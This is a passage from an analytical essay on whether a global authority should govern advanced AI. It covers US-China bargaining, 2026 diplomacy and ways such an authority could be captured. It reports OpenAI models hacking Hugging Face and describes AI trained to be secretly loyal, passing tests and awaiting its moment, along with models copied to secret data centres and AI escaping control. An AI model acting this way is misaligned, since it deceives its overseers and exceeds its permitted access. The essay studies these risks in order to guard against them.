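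If a successful attack would bring a large gain, such as lasting control of the world, inspections may make things worse by showing a state that its rival is defenceless. Keeping the peace then requires removing that gain or outweighing it. Sabotage could do this if it almost never failed. Destroying both sides' computers could also do it, if leaders would really wreck their own economies on incomplete evidence. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike would be more dependable than either, as long as Fearon is right that AI cannot find and disable them. If he is wrong, the argument for an authority able to overrule every state is at its strongest. But that authority would have to keep everyone, including itself, from building the AI that makes conquest worthwhile, or whoever controlled the authority could take that gain for themselves.

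## Would the major powers agree, and could the attempt provoke an attack?

No existing body could force the United States or China to submit to an authority strong enough to overrule them, so both would have to consent. They would have to agree while one was ahead in AI and neither knew how much time was left.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous race. Suppose the United States has a 75 per cent chance of winning a race to superintelligence and China has a 25 per cent chance. The winner gets everything, worth 100, but racing carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 67.5 to the United States and 22.5 to China. If a joint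 project were safe, they would have the full 100 to divide, and both would be better off with any split that gave the United States more than 67.5 and China more than 22.5.

With these odds, the United States would accept an equal split only if it put the risk of catastrophe above a third. A leading country that puts the risk lower will want a larger share, which Forethought's plan would give it.

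Fearon gave three reasons why states miss such bargains. The first is that some things are hard to divide, though he thought governments could usually find a way around this. The second is that governments know things about their own strength that their rivals do not, and have reasons to bluff. The third, which matters most for AI, is that a state that will be stronger later may be unable to commit now to treating its rival well.

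### A promise that nobody can enforce

Say that China is behind, and that of the 100 at stake between the two countries, 10 will come in the years before AGI and 90 afterwards. If China fought now, it would have an even chance of winning everything and would suffer damage worth 20, so fighting is worth 30. The United States could offer it all of the first 10 and promise it half of the other 90, for a total of 55. Both governments would prefer this to war. But once the Americans had AGI, China could no longer fight for its 45, and nothing would make them hand it over. If China puts the chance that they will keep their word at $k$, waiting is better than fighting only when

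$$10 + 45k > 30, \quad\text{so}\quad k > \frac{20}{45} \approx 44\%.$$

If AGI were further off, so that 40 of the 100 came before it, the United States could give China enough in advance that China would have no reason to fight, even if it expected nothing later. Similarly, in Fearon's own model, the danger comes from a large, rapid shift in power. Slower AI progress would therefore make an agreement easier to reach, and would also give researchers more time to make the technology safe.

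The damage from a war matters even more. If the damage to China from fighting a nuclear power were 80 instead of 20, war would be worth −30, and China would wait however little it trusted Washington. China would also never become helpless if it kept its nuclear deterrent. The theory therefore predicts a war over AGI only if China expects to lose its deterrent and thinks it could survive attacking first. Sabotage is much less damaging than war, so a frightened country that is behind would probably try it first.

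### What each side would give up

A country that leads in AI faces a related problem, because a concession can weaken the state that makes it. In Fearon's example, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland in 1939 because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use his new position to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Similarly, if the United States paused AI development or sold China its best chips, China could use the time or the chips to overtake it, and the United States might never regain its lead.

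Some Americans would therefore like to cooperate while keeping the lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he wrote that this would require China's help but that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by criticizing "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's position makes sense for a country that does not trust its rival, but to the rival it looks like a request to stay in second place permanently.

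The United States could still gain a good deal from an agreement. Partners would share the cost of training, and the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could guarantee its supply of them. An agreement that included China might also lower the chance of a war over Taiwan that could cut off most of the world's AI chips. American bargaining power may not last. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own industry. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China catches up, access to advanced chips will no longer be one of the best things the United States can offer it.

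China might be attracted by an enforced tie, or at least a guaranteed share, in place of a race it may lose. To get this, it would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, where they would learn both how far behind it was and where to strike. Stalin had the same worry about inspectors in 1946. Inspections would be worth that risk only if they restrained the United States just as firmly. China would join Forethought's project as a minority shareholder, with the United States largely in control, so it would not get a tie.

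Other countries would give up less, because most have little chance of building AGI themselves. In return for restraint, Forethought proposes giving them profits, cheap access to AI and a promise to respect their sovereignty. China may make them a competing offer. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan has a small nuclear arsenal, so it might also worry about what a dominant AI coalition could do to it. An authority founded by one group of countries could push the rest into a rival group, and the race would continue between the two.

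### Would the strongest state keep its word after AGI?

A promise to share wealth is easier to believe than a promise to respect sovereignty. If AGI made its owners enormously rich, they could give everyone else a few per cent of their income and hardly notice. But respecting other countries' sovereignty would mean leaving them free to build their own weapons or AI, which the owners might come to see as a threat. So even a government that shared its wealth generously could still insist on disarming everyone else.

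China would need less trust if it kept some way to retaliate that AGI did not remove, such as submarines the Americans could not find, because it could then still fight for its share. The kill switches in Forethought's project and the exposed data centres in Plan A are substitutes for such a deterrent, but both would stop working once the stronger side could secretly copy its models and run them elsewhere.

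Rivals can also build trust by exchanging small concessions, none of them large enough to be worth cheating over. This works badly if any one step is decisive. A government that had behaved well for nine rounds might cheat in the tenth if doing so would give it control of the world, and a rival that expected this would have less reason to cooperate in the ninth. Plan A would raise the permitted level of AI gradually, partly to avoid any single decisive step, but this helps only if AI's military value also rises gradually.

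Developers might try to build the promise into the AI itself by training a joint project's systems to refuse any order to attack another country, and letting foreign experts inspect the training. This would bind future leaders as well as present ones. But researchers cannot yet reliably verify how a model will behave in new situations, and anyone who controlled the model and enough chips could retrain it.

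For now, the promises depend heavily on President Trump and President Xi Jinping. In Shenzhen in November, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. A treaty would bind his successors more firmly, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and Congress could still override it later.

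### A last chance to strike

If outsiders do not believe the promises, founding an authority could cause the attack it is meant to prevent. Governments would have to negotiate a joint AGI project at least partly in public, pass laws for it and build its data centres. A country left out would learn roughly when the project expected to become unbeatable, and would know that attacking after that would be hopeless.

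Japan was in a somewhat similar position in 1941, when it attacked a much stronger country partly because it expected its position to get worse. The United States had cut off its oil and was building a fleet that Japan could not match. American restrictions on AI chips are much milder than that embargo, and Japan did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. But the example shows that a weaker state may attack even when its chances are poor, if it expects them to get worse soon.

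The danger would be greatest while the coalition was still vulnerable but clearly about to become dominant. In the example with China, an outsider that expected nothing after AGI would fight if its chance of winning was above 30 per cent, since war would then be worth more than the 10 it could get by waiting. A coalition that already had a 75 per cent chance of winning would be fairly safe, because the outsider's chance would be only 25 per cent, but a coalition that was evenly matched with the outsider today and expected to be invincible in two years would be at risk of attack.

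History gives some reason to expect a response short of a military attack. When only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own and did not attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. A country outside the coalition would probably begin with spying, sabotage and a faster AI programme of its own. But it would have less time than Stalin had if the coalition were about to start an intelligence explosion.

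Founders could reduce the risk by bringing in every country capable of a serious attack before they built anything dangerous. They could also leave outsiders' nuclear forces alone and agree not to train stronger models for a fixed period after the founding, so that nobody faced a deadline. An authority that only restricted AI would be less provocative than a joint project because it would not build anything that could be used to conquer outsiders. But a country that refused to join the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would still face a chip shortage and the threat of air strikes.

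All this supports Bostrom's advice to start early, since founding an authority is less threatening when nobody expects it to dominate soon. But starting early is also risky, because if the great powers began serious negotiations over who should control superintelligence, governments that had never taken the idea seriously might conclude that they were about to lose a race.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

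American and Chinese diplomacy is still far from any of these bargains. The two governments discussed AI in September 2026 during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Their officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, without much result. At the 2026 talks, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

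Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name sounds more ambitious than it is. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts together. The Chinese text calls it a dialogue on AI and has the next exchange happening "in" November, where the American text has "by" November.

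The White House did not say what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

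In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place, unless the leaders' meeting on 19 November counts. They talked for about an hour about AI, trade and several other subjects. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He listed this among the main achievements of the trip. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does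 not mention this agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. Neither account describes any exchange on testing models.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The AI talks began as part of the trade relationship, so they may suffer if it does. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres.

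### How much would these steps help?

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If an American model did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from Washington could calm them. In the game between two frightened states, such a warning would make each side think the other was less likely to be about to strike. But a government that really was attacking could use the channel to claim the attack was an accident, and its rival would have no independent way to check.

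The agreement on military decisions would do little to prevent a safe first strike, because a frightened leader would order one deliberately. AI could find every enemy submarine and plan the whole operation, and a human would still be involved if a president gave the order. Neither country can easily verify how the other's armed forces make decisions. The agreement is more useful against the separate but real danger of a war started by faulty software. It mainly extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

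The two governments have not announced any measure that would let inspectors into data centres, limit the size of training runs or penalize a country that breaks its commitments. The incident channel resembles the secure lines between officials that Scher and colleagues propose setting up well before negotiating any limits.

### Is more possible?

Trump has argued that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States. Just before meeting Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, though Xi then spoke beside him about a shared responsibility to manage the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump again opposed global regulation in Shenzhen. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepts dialogue but says it must not "drift toward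 global governance". Better ways to detect cheating would not resolve his objection, because he opposes an international authority in principle.

Bessent takes a middle position. He thinks a technological lead is America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but he also says the need to manage new kinds of risk will grow as AI advances. He does not see the military agreement as a concession in the competition with China. This administration might be more willing to accept a bargain between two governments, like Plan A, than any plan with a global regulator, but the bargain would still require inspectors and limits that Trump has shown no sign of wanting.

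Most hopeful analysts expect only modest progress at first. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, because that would give their officials room to work. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the need for cooperation was growing and the two sides should build up their dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, would start with farm trade, because easy agreements build trust.

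Amodei proposed a more ambitious sequence of steps to the UN Security Council in September. Countries would first agree on things that none of them could object to, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global system of alerts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Council for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

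The United States and China have started with the alerts, the easiest part because neither has to reveal anything until it chooses to. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would not be much harder, since neither country would fall behind by complying. Verification would be the first test of whether they can overcome the problem Fearon described, because each would have to reveal something valuable before knowing how the other would use it.

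## How could a global authority become tyrannical or be captured?

An authority able to hold the United States and China to an agreement would have even more power over everyone else. Bostrom briefly lists several risks. Competition between states does some good, and a strong authority might end it as well as war. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, the regime might never allow experiments that could show people a better way to live. A global institution would also be further from its citizens than national governments are, so people might see it as less legitimate, and its officials could more easily become sluggish or drift away from the public interest.

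People could live with a slow, distant bureaucracy and perhaps reform it. Losing every alternative is much more serious because it could make a bad government permanent.

### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). According to Caplan, totalitarian regimes try to remake human nature, which requires terror and control of almost everything. He asks whether it was luck that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long, since authoritarian governments often have.

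Caplan thinks it largely was. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Hitler's generals had wanted a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Economic failure did not bring down their systems either. Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The important change was in the leadership. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan believes the Soviet Union could have survived if the party had considered only hardliners for the top job.

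New leaders tended to be milder mainly because freer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they could see that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad and eventually falls so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. Officials of a world government would have no better system to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the twentieth century.

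He estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Parents are free to use cheap genetic screening for personality | 3% |
| Governments heavily regulate the same screening | 10% |

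Caplan admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. His figures imply at most a 20 per cent chance of all countries merging into one, since a higher chance, multiplied by his 25 per cent risk of tyranny after a merger, would exceed his total of 5 per cent. A world whose countries had merged would probably differ from today's in many other ways, so the figures do not show that unification by itself would make tyranny 250 times more likely.

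Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian later, and no free country would then exist outside it. He also doubted that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the world, because modern communications would prevent it from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. This second argument is weaker if there is an intelligence explosion, since a lead of a few months might then be enough to subjugate the world.

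Caplan's argument is about a government that controls ordinary life everywhere. An authority that only licensed AI training would leave nearly 200 countries with different political systems, which their officials could still compare. The argument is much stronger if the authority keeps acquiring powers or owns an AI capable of ruling the world.

### What AI would change

Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from secret doubters inside the party. Caplan worried more about brain scans that could expose such doubters, drugs or genetic selection that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

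Advanced AI might let a ruler do without most officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could allow a tiny group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. Usurpers have always needed other people's help, and people sometimes refuse, whereas AI soldiers and administrators trained to obey one leader would not. During the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, as Bostrom notes, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. But troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

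AI could also make surveillance extensive enough to cover the regime's own officials. A secret police force has only enough people to listen to some calls and read some letters, while AI could go through nearly everything a population writes or says. This partly answers Caplan's point about hidden doubters. Someone who kept every doubt private might still escape notice, but would find it hard to recruit allies.

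A dictator's death might not end the regime either. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue it for millions of years. Computers can keep many copies of the same information and correct any that change, so AI officials could apply a founder's instructions without the gradual changes that come with each human generation. The three researchers say such an institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A strong global authority would come close to meeting those conditions.

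Lock-in could also serve good purposes, such as holding the authority to a promise never to attack anyone. But the authority's founders would have to write the promise correctly at the start, because lock-in would also preserve their mistakes. *AGI and Lock-In* is mainly about whether lock-in would be possible, rather than how likely anyone is to attempt it.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

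Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could end up governing the world without anyone planning it. If developers learn how to make AI reliably follow instructions, the project must decide whose instructions count. The obvious answer is its own governing board. The board would settle cases where the AI's written rules were unclear and decide when to change those rules. It would then control the project's AI and every later system that AI helped to build.

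If there is a large intelligence explosion, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, and the project gains a decisive strategic advantage before other states can stop it. The project could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice, and for a time its board would decide what happened to everyone else.

The risk of tyranny or capture depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, how much the AI project needs from outsiders, and who runs it. A company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take control by force. No domestic authority has that power over a government project, but foreign countries could still demand a copy of its models by threatening war or refusing to supply chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be harder to threaten, so it would be safer from attack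 but also less constrained.

Forethought still prefers a coalition to a single government because its members could restrain one another. A footnote in the forum version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, gives a very simple model. It assumes that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses at any given time. If $n$ leaders would have to act together to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them have such impulses is $0.2^n$, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders.

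This assumes that each country's politics is independent of the others', but political movements often spread across borders. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance of an authoritarian wave, during which each leader has a 70 per cent chance of such impulses, and that the chance is about 14.4 per cent at other times. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance for all four is now

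$$0.1 \times 0.7^4 + 0.9 \times 0.144^4 \approx 2.4\%,$$

or about 15 times higher. A permanent authority would also face the risk again whenever its members changed leaders. Over 20 complete changes of leadership, a risk of 0.16 per cent each time adds up to about 3 per cent, and a risk of 2.4 per cent adds up to about 39 per cent. On the other hand, four aspiring dictators might not cooperate, since each would want to be in charge.

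One reader of the forum version thought the discussion overlooked the AI itself. The reader argued that if a superintelligence permanently prevented anyone from overthrowing human rule, the AI would be in control. Humans would remain in charge only if the AGI gave governments the means to prevent another AGI and then deleted itself. This argument applies to an AI that enforces a constitution nobody can amend, but it goes too far if the AI accepts correction and people can still change its instructions.

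A global authority could become tyrannical or be captured in at least four ways. Its strongest member could seize it, its staff or executives could take it over, its inspectors could gradually gain more power, or a bloc of countries or the followers of an ideology could win control through the authority's own rules.

### Seizure by the strongest member

The United States is the strongest member in Forethought's design. Forethought considers the danger that the American government might take full control of the data centres after creating AGI, so the other founders would have kill switches and pieces of the key to the models.

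Both safeguards work only if the other founders act in time. Once enough of them have unlocked a model for use, an American team might copy it to a secret data centre. Shutting down the official data centres would then deprive the other founders of the AI but leave the United States with its copy. The founders might have only a few days to decide, with doubtful evidence and an American president insisting that nothing was wrong. They would also know that a shutdown could make the coalition lose its lead over China.

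American allies might not feel free to refuse Washington anyway. Japan, South Korea and Germany depend heavily on the United States for their defence, and Washington might be able to obtain a piece of the key just by threatening to withdraw that protection. Forethought suggests that the smaller founders form a coalition before they approach Washington. That would probably help them negotiate better terms, but it would not help much against a country that already had superintelligence.

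A system that stops automatically when members withdraw their consent is harder to seize than one that somebody has to switch off. Under Bostrom's proposal, data centres would stop unless they received a regular signal from several countries. Anyone trying to seize the system would have to obtain those countries' signals, remove the locks from the chips or move the AI to chips without locks. Each of these would take time, but an AI able to help with the engineering might shorten that time considerably.

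An authority that only restricted AI would have no superintelligence to steal. The strongest member could still expel the inspectors and seize the computers on its territory, but it would then have to train a dangerous model, which would give other countries some time to respond.

### Seizure by staff or executives

Insiders might be able to capture the authority more easily than a government could, since they would be operating its controls. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how the head of a project could train AI to be secretly loyal to him. The system would pass its security tests, be deployed in armies and government offices, and wait for the right moment to act. If it also helped to train later systems, it might give them the same loyalty.

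Even without a hidden loyalty, a few senior people could keep the best AI to themselves. They could use it to plan strategy, persuade officials, break into computer systems and design weapons, while everyone else had only weaker models. The board might not find out until they were too powerful to dismiss.

Forethought uses this kind of danger as an argument against letting a private company build the first AGI. A chief executive could outwit the company's board, collude with it or ignore it once AGI existed. But the director of an international project might do the same with a board of nine governments. Secrecy as strict as MAGIC's would help keep spies out, but it would also make this easier because few people could notice a plot or report it.

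Forethought's draft treaty says the rules for the AI's goals should prevent loyalty to any one country or person. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that auditors test models for secret loyalties and that several parties have access to the most capable systems. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one independent provider, so that an insider would have to corrupt several companies' systems instead of one.

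A written rule does not stop someone from secretly training the AI to break it. Auditors have no test that can rule out a well-hidden loyalty to that person, and if they use the project's own AI for testing, that AI may protect the plotter. Having several developers is a stronger safeguard because it does not depend on finding every flaw in one system. It works less well if the developers share code or train their models on one another's output, since either might spread a hidden loyalty from one system to another.

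Having several developers would also weaken the main advantage of a single project, which is that nobody has to race. Thieves would have more places to steal from, and one developer might rush ahead. Forethought's proposal would let the project hire more than one company. That might be a reasonable compromise if the board could make all the companies stop at the same time, although whoever controlled the board would then have that power.

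### An inspectorate that keeps gaining power

An inspectorate could become oppressive even if nobody intended it to. It might begin by counting chips in large data centres, but better algorithms would force it to search smaller and smaller sites and to police research as well. Each extension of its powers might be necessary to keep the previous ones useful.

Caplan describes how this could happen with a global environmental agency. Environmental policy affects so much of the economy that an agency able to enforce it would end up running much of what national governments do now. That would make a world government substantially more likely, though not inevitable. AI could affect even more of the economy than environmental policy does.

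A crisis could quickly make a global authority tyrannical. Bostrom imagines that after a few attackers had destroyed great cities with easily made nuclear bombs, the public would probably accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If a secret AI project nearly succeeded, people might accept searches of private homes and computers. Governments might keep those powers long after the crisis. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on a hypothetical system of compulsory cameras in homes, which the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might obey the law for years, but the cameras would still be there if somebody worse took power.

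Inspectors would also have a good excuse for secrecy, because explaining why they had banned a training method might teach people how to use it. Bostrom cites a similar dispute over nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. An AI inspectorate could use secrecy to hide its mistakes, and outside scientists might be unable to show that a ban was unnecessary.

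One safeguard is surveillance that works only with the permission of several independent parties. For example, records from a data centre could be encrypted so that inspectors could read them only if a court and representatives of two rival countries all agreed. No single official could then search them for political enemies. Bostrom calls this kind of arrangement "structured transparency". He thinks there might be no fundamental technical barrier to it, but treats the likelihood of achieving it in practice as a separate question.

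The parties could still collude. For instance, China and the United States might each agree to let the other spy on its own dissidents. The designers would probably include a way to act without permission in an emergency, which officials could abuse by treating ordinary situations as emergencies. Without this exception, a government could protect a secret project by refusing permission until it was too late.

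Bostrom also argues that building a careful system in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing governments from building a worse one in a panic. This is plausible if the existing system works well enough that frightened governments leave its safeguards alone. Otherwise they might keep its surveillance and remove its safeguards, which would make oppression easier than if the system had never existed.

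An expiry date, like the one in Forethought's draft treaty, puts the burden on people who want the authority to keep its powers. But by that date the authority might be too powerful for anyone to remove. In a treaty that restricts AI, a fixed date would also let every country know when the race was due to resume and secretly prepare for it. It might be better to let the most intrusive powers, such as the right to search homes, expire at different times while the limits on training remain in force.

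### Capture by an ideology or a bloc

A bloc of countries could also gain control by winning votes. Forethought worries that a global democracy might be more authoritarian than a coalition of democratic countries. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of the idea of rule by a strongman or the armed forces. In eight countries that Forethought considers likely members of an AGI project, including the United States, Britain and Japan, the figure was 31 per cent.

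The 64 per cent figure can give a misleading impression of the typical country. It appears to come from a survey by the Pew Research Center (2024), which found a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries. Forethought probably counted each country according to its population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, and support for authoritarian rule was among the highest there. The survey therefore supports Forethought's objection to giving every person one vote more than it supports an objection to giving every country one. (Forethought opposes one vote per country for a different reason: about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States.)

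The survey is also limited because it did not include China and asked people about governing their own countries, not about giving a foreign strongman power over them. Even by the lower figure, nearly a third of people in the likely member countries were open to authoritarian rule.

Forethought also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving from one ruler to 100 million voters. That is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and including all 8 billion people would add less than two more. This is a reason to fear a dictator more than a narrow coalition. But this measure makes excluding most of humanity seem unimportant, and the people excluded would have good reason to disagree.

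To stop a bloc from taking over, Forethought would admit mainly democracies as founders, require a two-thirds majority for major decisions and fix each country's share of the votes. If every person had a vote instead, the country whose population grew fastest could take control, and AGI might make very rapid growth possible through digital citizens or children gestated in artificial wombs and raised by robots. Forethought accepts that fixed shares could eventually become very unfair as populations changed.

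Democratic members might not remain democratic. A two-thirds rule makes it harder for an authoritarian bloc to gain control, but it also makes that control harder to reverse. If a bloc once won two-thirds of the votes, it could write its ideology into the AI's goals. Afterwards it would need only slightly more than a third of the votes to block any attempt to change them back, and an AI that enforced those goals might prevent further votes altogether.

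Caplan expects the risk of totalitarianism to rise whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can save the world from a grave danger. He gives extreme environmentalism as a possible example. An authority created to prevent human extinction by AI would attract people with similarly urgent beliefs. They might be right about AI, but they could also treat every critic as willing to risk everyone's life. The best protection is probably for countries to keep governing themselves differently in matters outside the authority's narrow field, so that people can see alternatives and dissidents have somewhere to go.

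### When safeguards protect the cheat

All these safeguards let somebody refuse permission or stop the authority from acting, and a country that is breaking the rules can use them too. Suppose nine founders vote on whether the authority should act. Each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a justified action, such as closing a secret AI project, and a 20 per cent chance of supporting an abusive one. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

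| Votes required | Justified action passes | Abusive action passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 0.03% |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | About 1 in 2 million |

Requiring unanimity would almost eliminate abuse, but it would also prevent the authority from doing its job most of the time. Requiring six of the nine votes looks much better, but this rule is vulnerable to loyal voting blocs. Suppose one founder has three allies that always vote with it. If that founder starts a secret project, only five votes are available against it, so the authority can never act. If the same founder proposes something abusive, it already has four votes and needs only two of the other five. The bloc raises the proposal's chance of passing from 0.3 per cent to about 26 per cent.

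An authority may also have only days to stop a breakout, while careful checks on its power take time. Scher and colleagues would let one member attack a suspected project without the Council's permission. This prevents a veto from protecting a cheater, but it also removes the check on the most dangerous action the authority's rules permit.

The authority could use different voting rules for different powers. A few members could have the right to halt a training run, while a large majority would have to approve releasing a powerful model, searching private property or using force. This would suit a body that only restricted AI, because a refusal would usually leave things as they were. It would be harder to sustain in a joint AGI project. If a few members could stop the project's work, an outside competitor might overtake it, so its leaders would soon want a way to overrule those members.

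Different rules would still not settle how the authority should act against a powerful country that defied the ban. A group of members large enough to block abuse might also be large enough to block enforcement. A neutral inspectorate with good evidence could make honest members more likely to vote for justified action and against abuse, but it could do little about members that put their alliance ahead of the evidence.

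### Would a race be more likely to produce a dictator?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". It would gather AI chips in central places, monitor training and track researchers, and a government could misuse all of these powers. They suggest reducing the danger by giving officials narrow powers, putting several countries in control and making the system transparent. They also point out that governments already do some of these things. The United States, for example, inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance, including of its own people. However, that surveillance gives little reassurance about how governments would use the treaty's powers.

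They mainly argue that racing carries far more risk of authoritarian rule than a halt does. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. The public would have little oversight of them, and they might make their power permanent. A halt would prevent this and give the world time to create institutions that could govern superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list concentration of power among the problems leaders might want to solve before lifting the restrictions.

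This is a strong argument against an unregulated race to an AI that its owners can control. It also explains why an authority that builds nothing is less dangerous than a joint AGI project. Inspectors could abuse a list of researchers or a registry of chips, but neither would let them defeat an army. The comparison is less favourable to such an authority if the treaty lasts for decades and the authority's powers keep growing, or if the treaty collapses and governments use the monitored data centres to build superintelligence.

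Scher and colleagues' warning about dictatorship is also in tension with the rest of their case, because they mainly expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. If they are right, racing would not leave a small group of people in charge for long. The warning matters most if they are wrong about control, because a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted would be safer for them and possibly much more dangerous for everyone else's freedom.

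## How should the risk of war be weighed against the risk of tyranny?

A global authority could prevent a catastrophic war and later become a tyranny. Whether it is worth creating depends on how much it would change the chance of each outcome and how bad each would be. Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear deterrence in the Cold War. Keeping nuclear weapons meant some risk of nuclear war, while giving them up meant a larger risk of domination by the rival superpower.

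Let $D_0$ be the probability of devastation without an authority and $D_1$ the probability with one. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the same for lasting tyranny, and let $L_D$ and $L_T$ be the losses from devastation and tyranny. On these two counts alone, an authority is worth having if

$$(D_0 - D_1)\,L_D > (T_1 - T_0)\,L_T.$$

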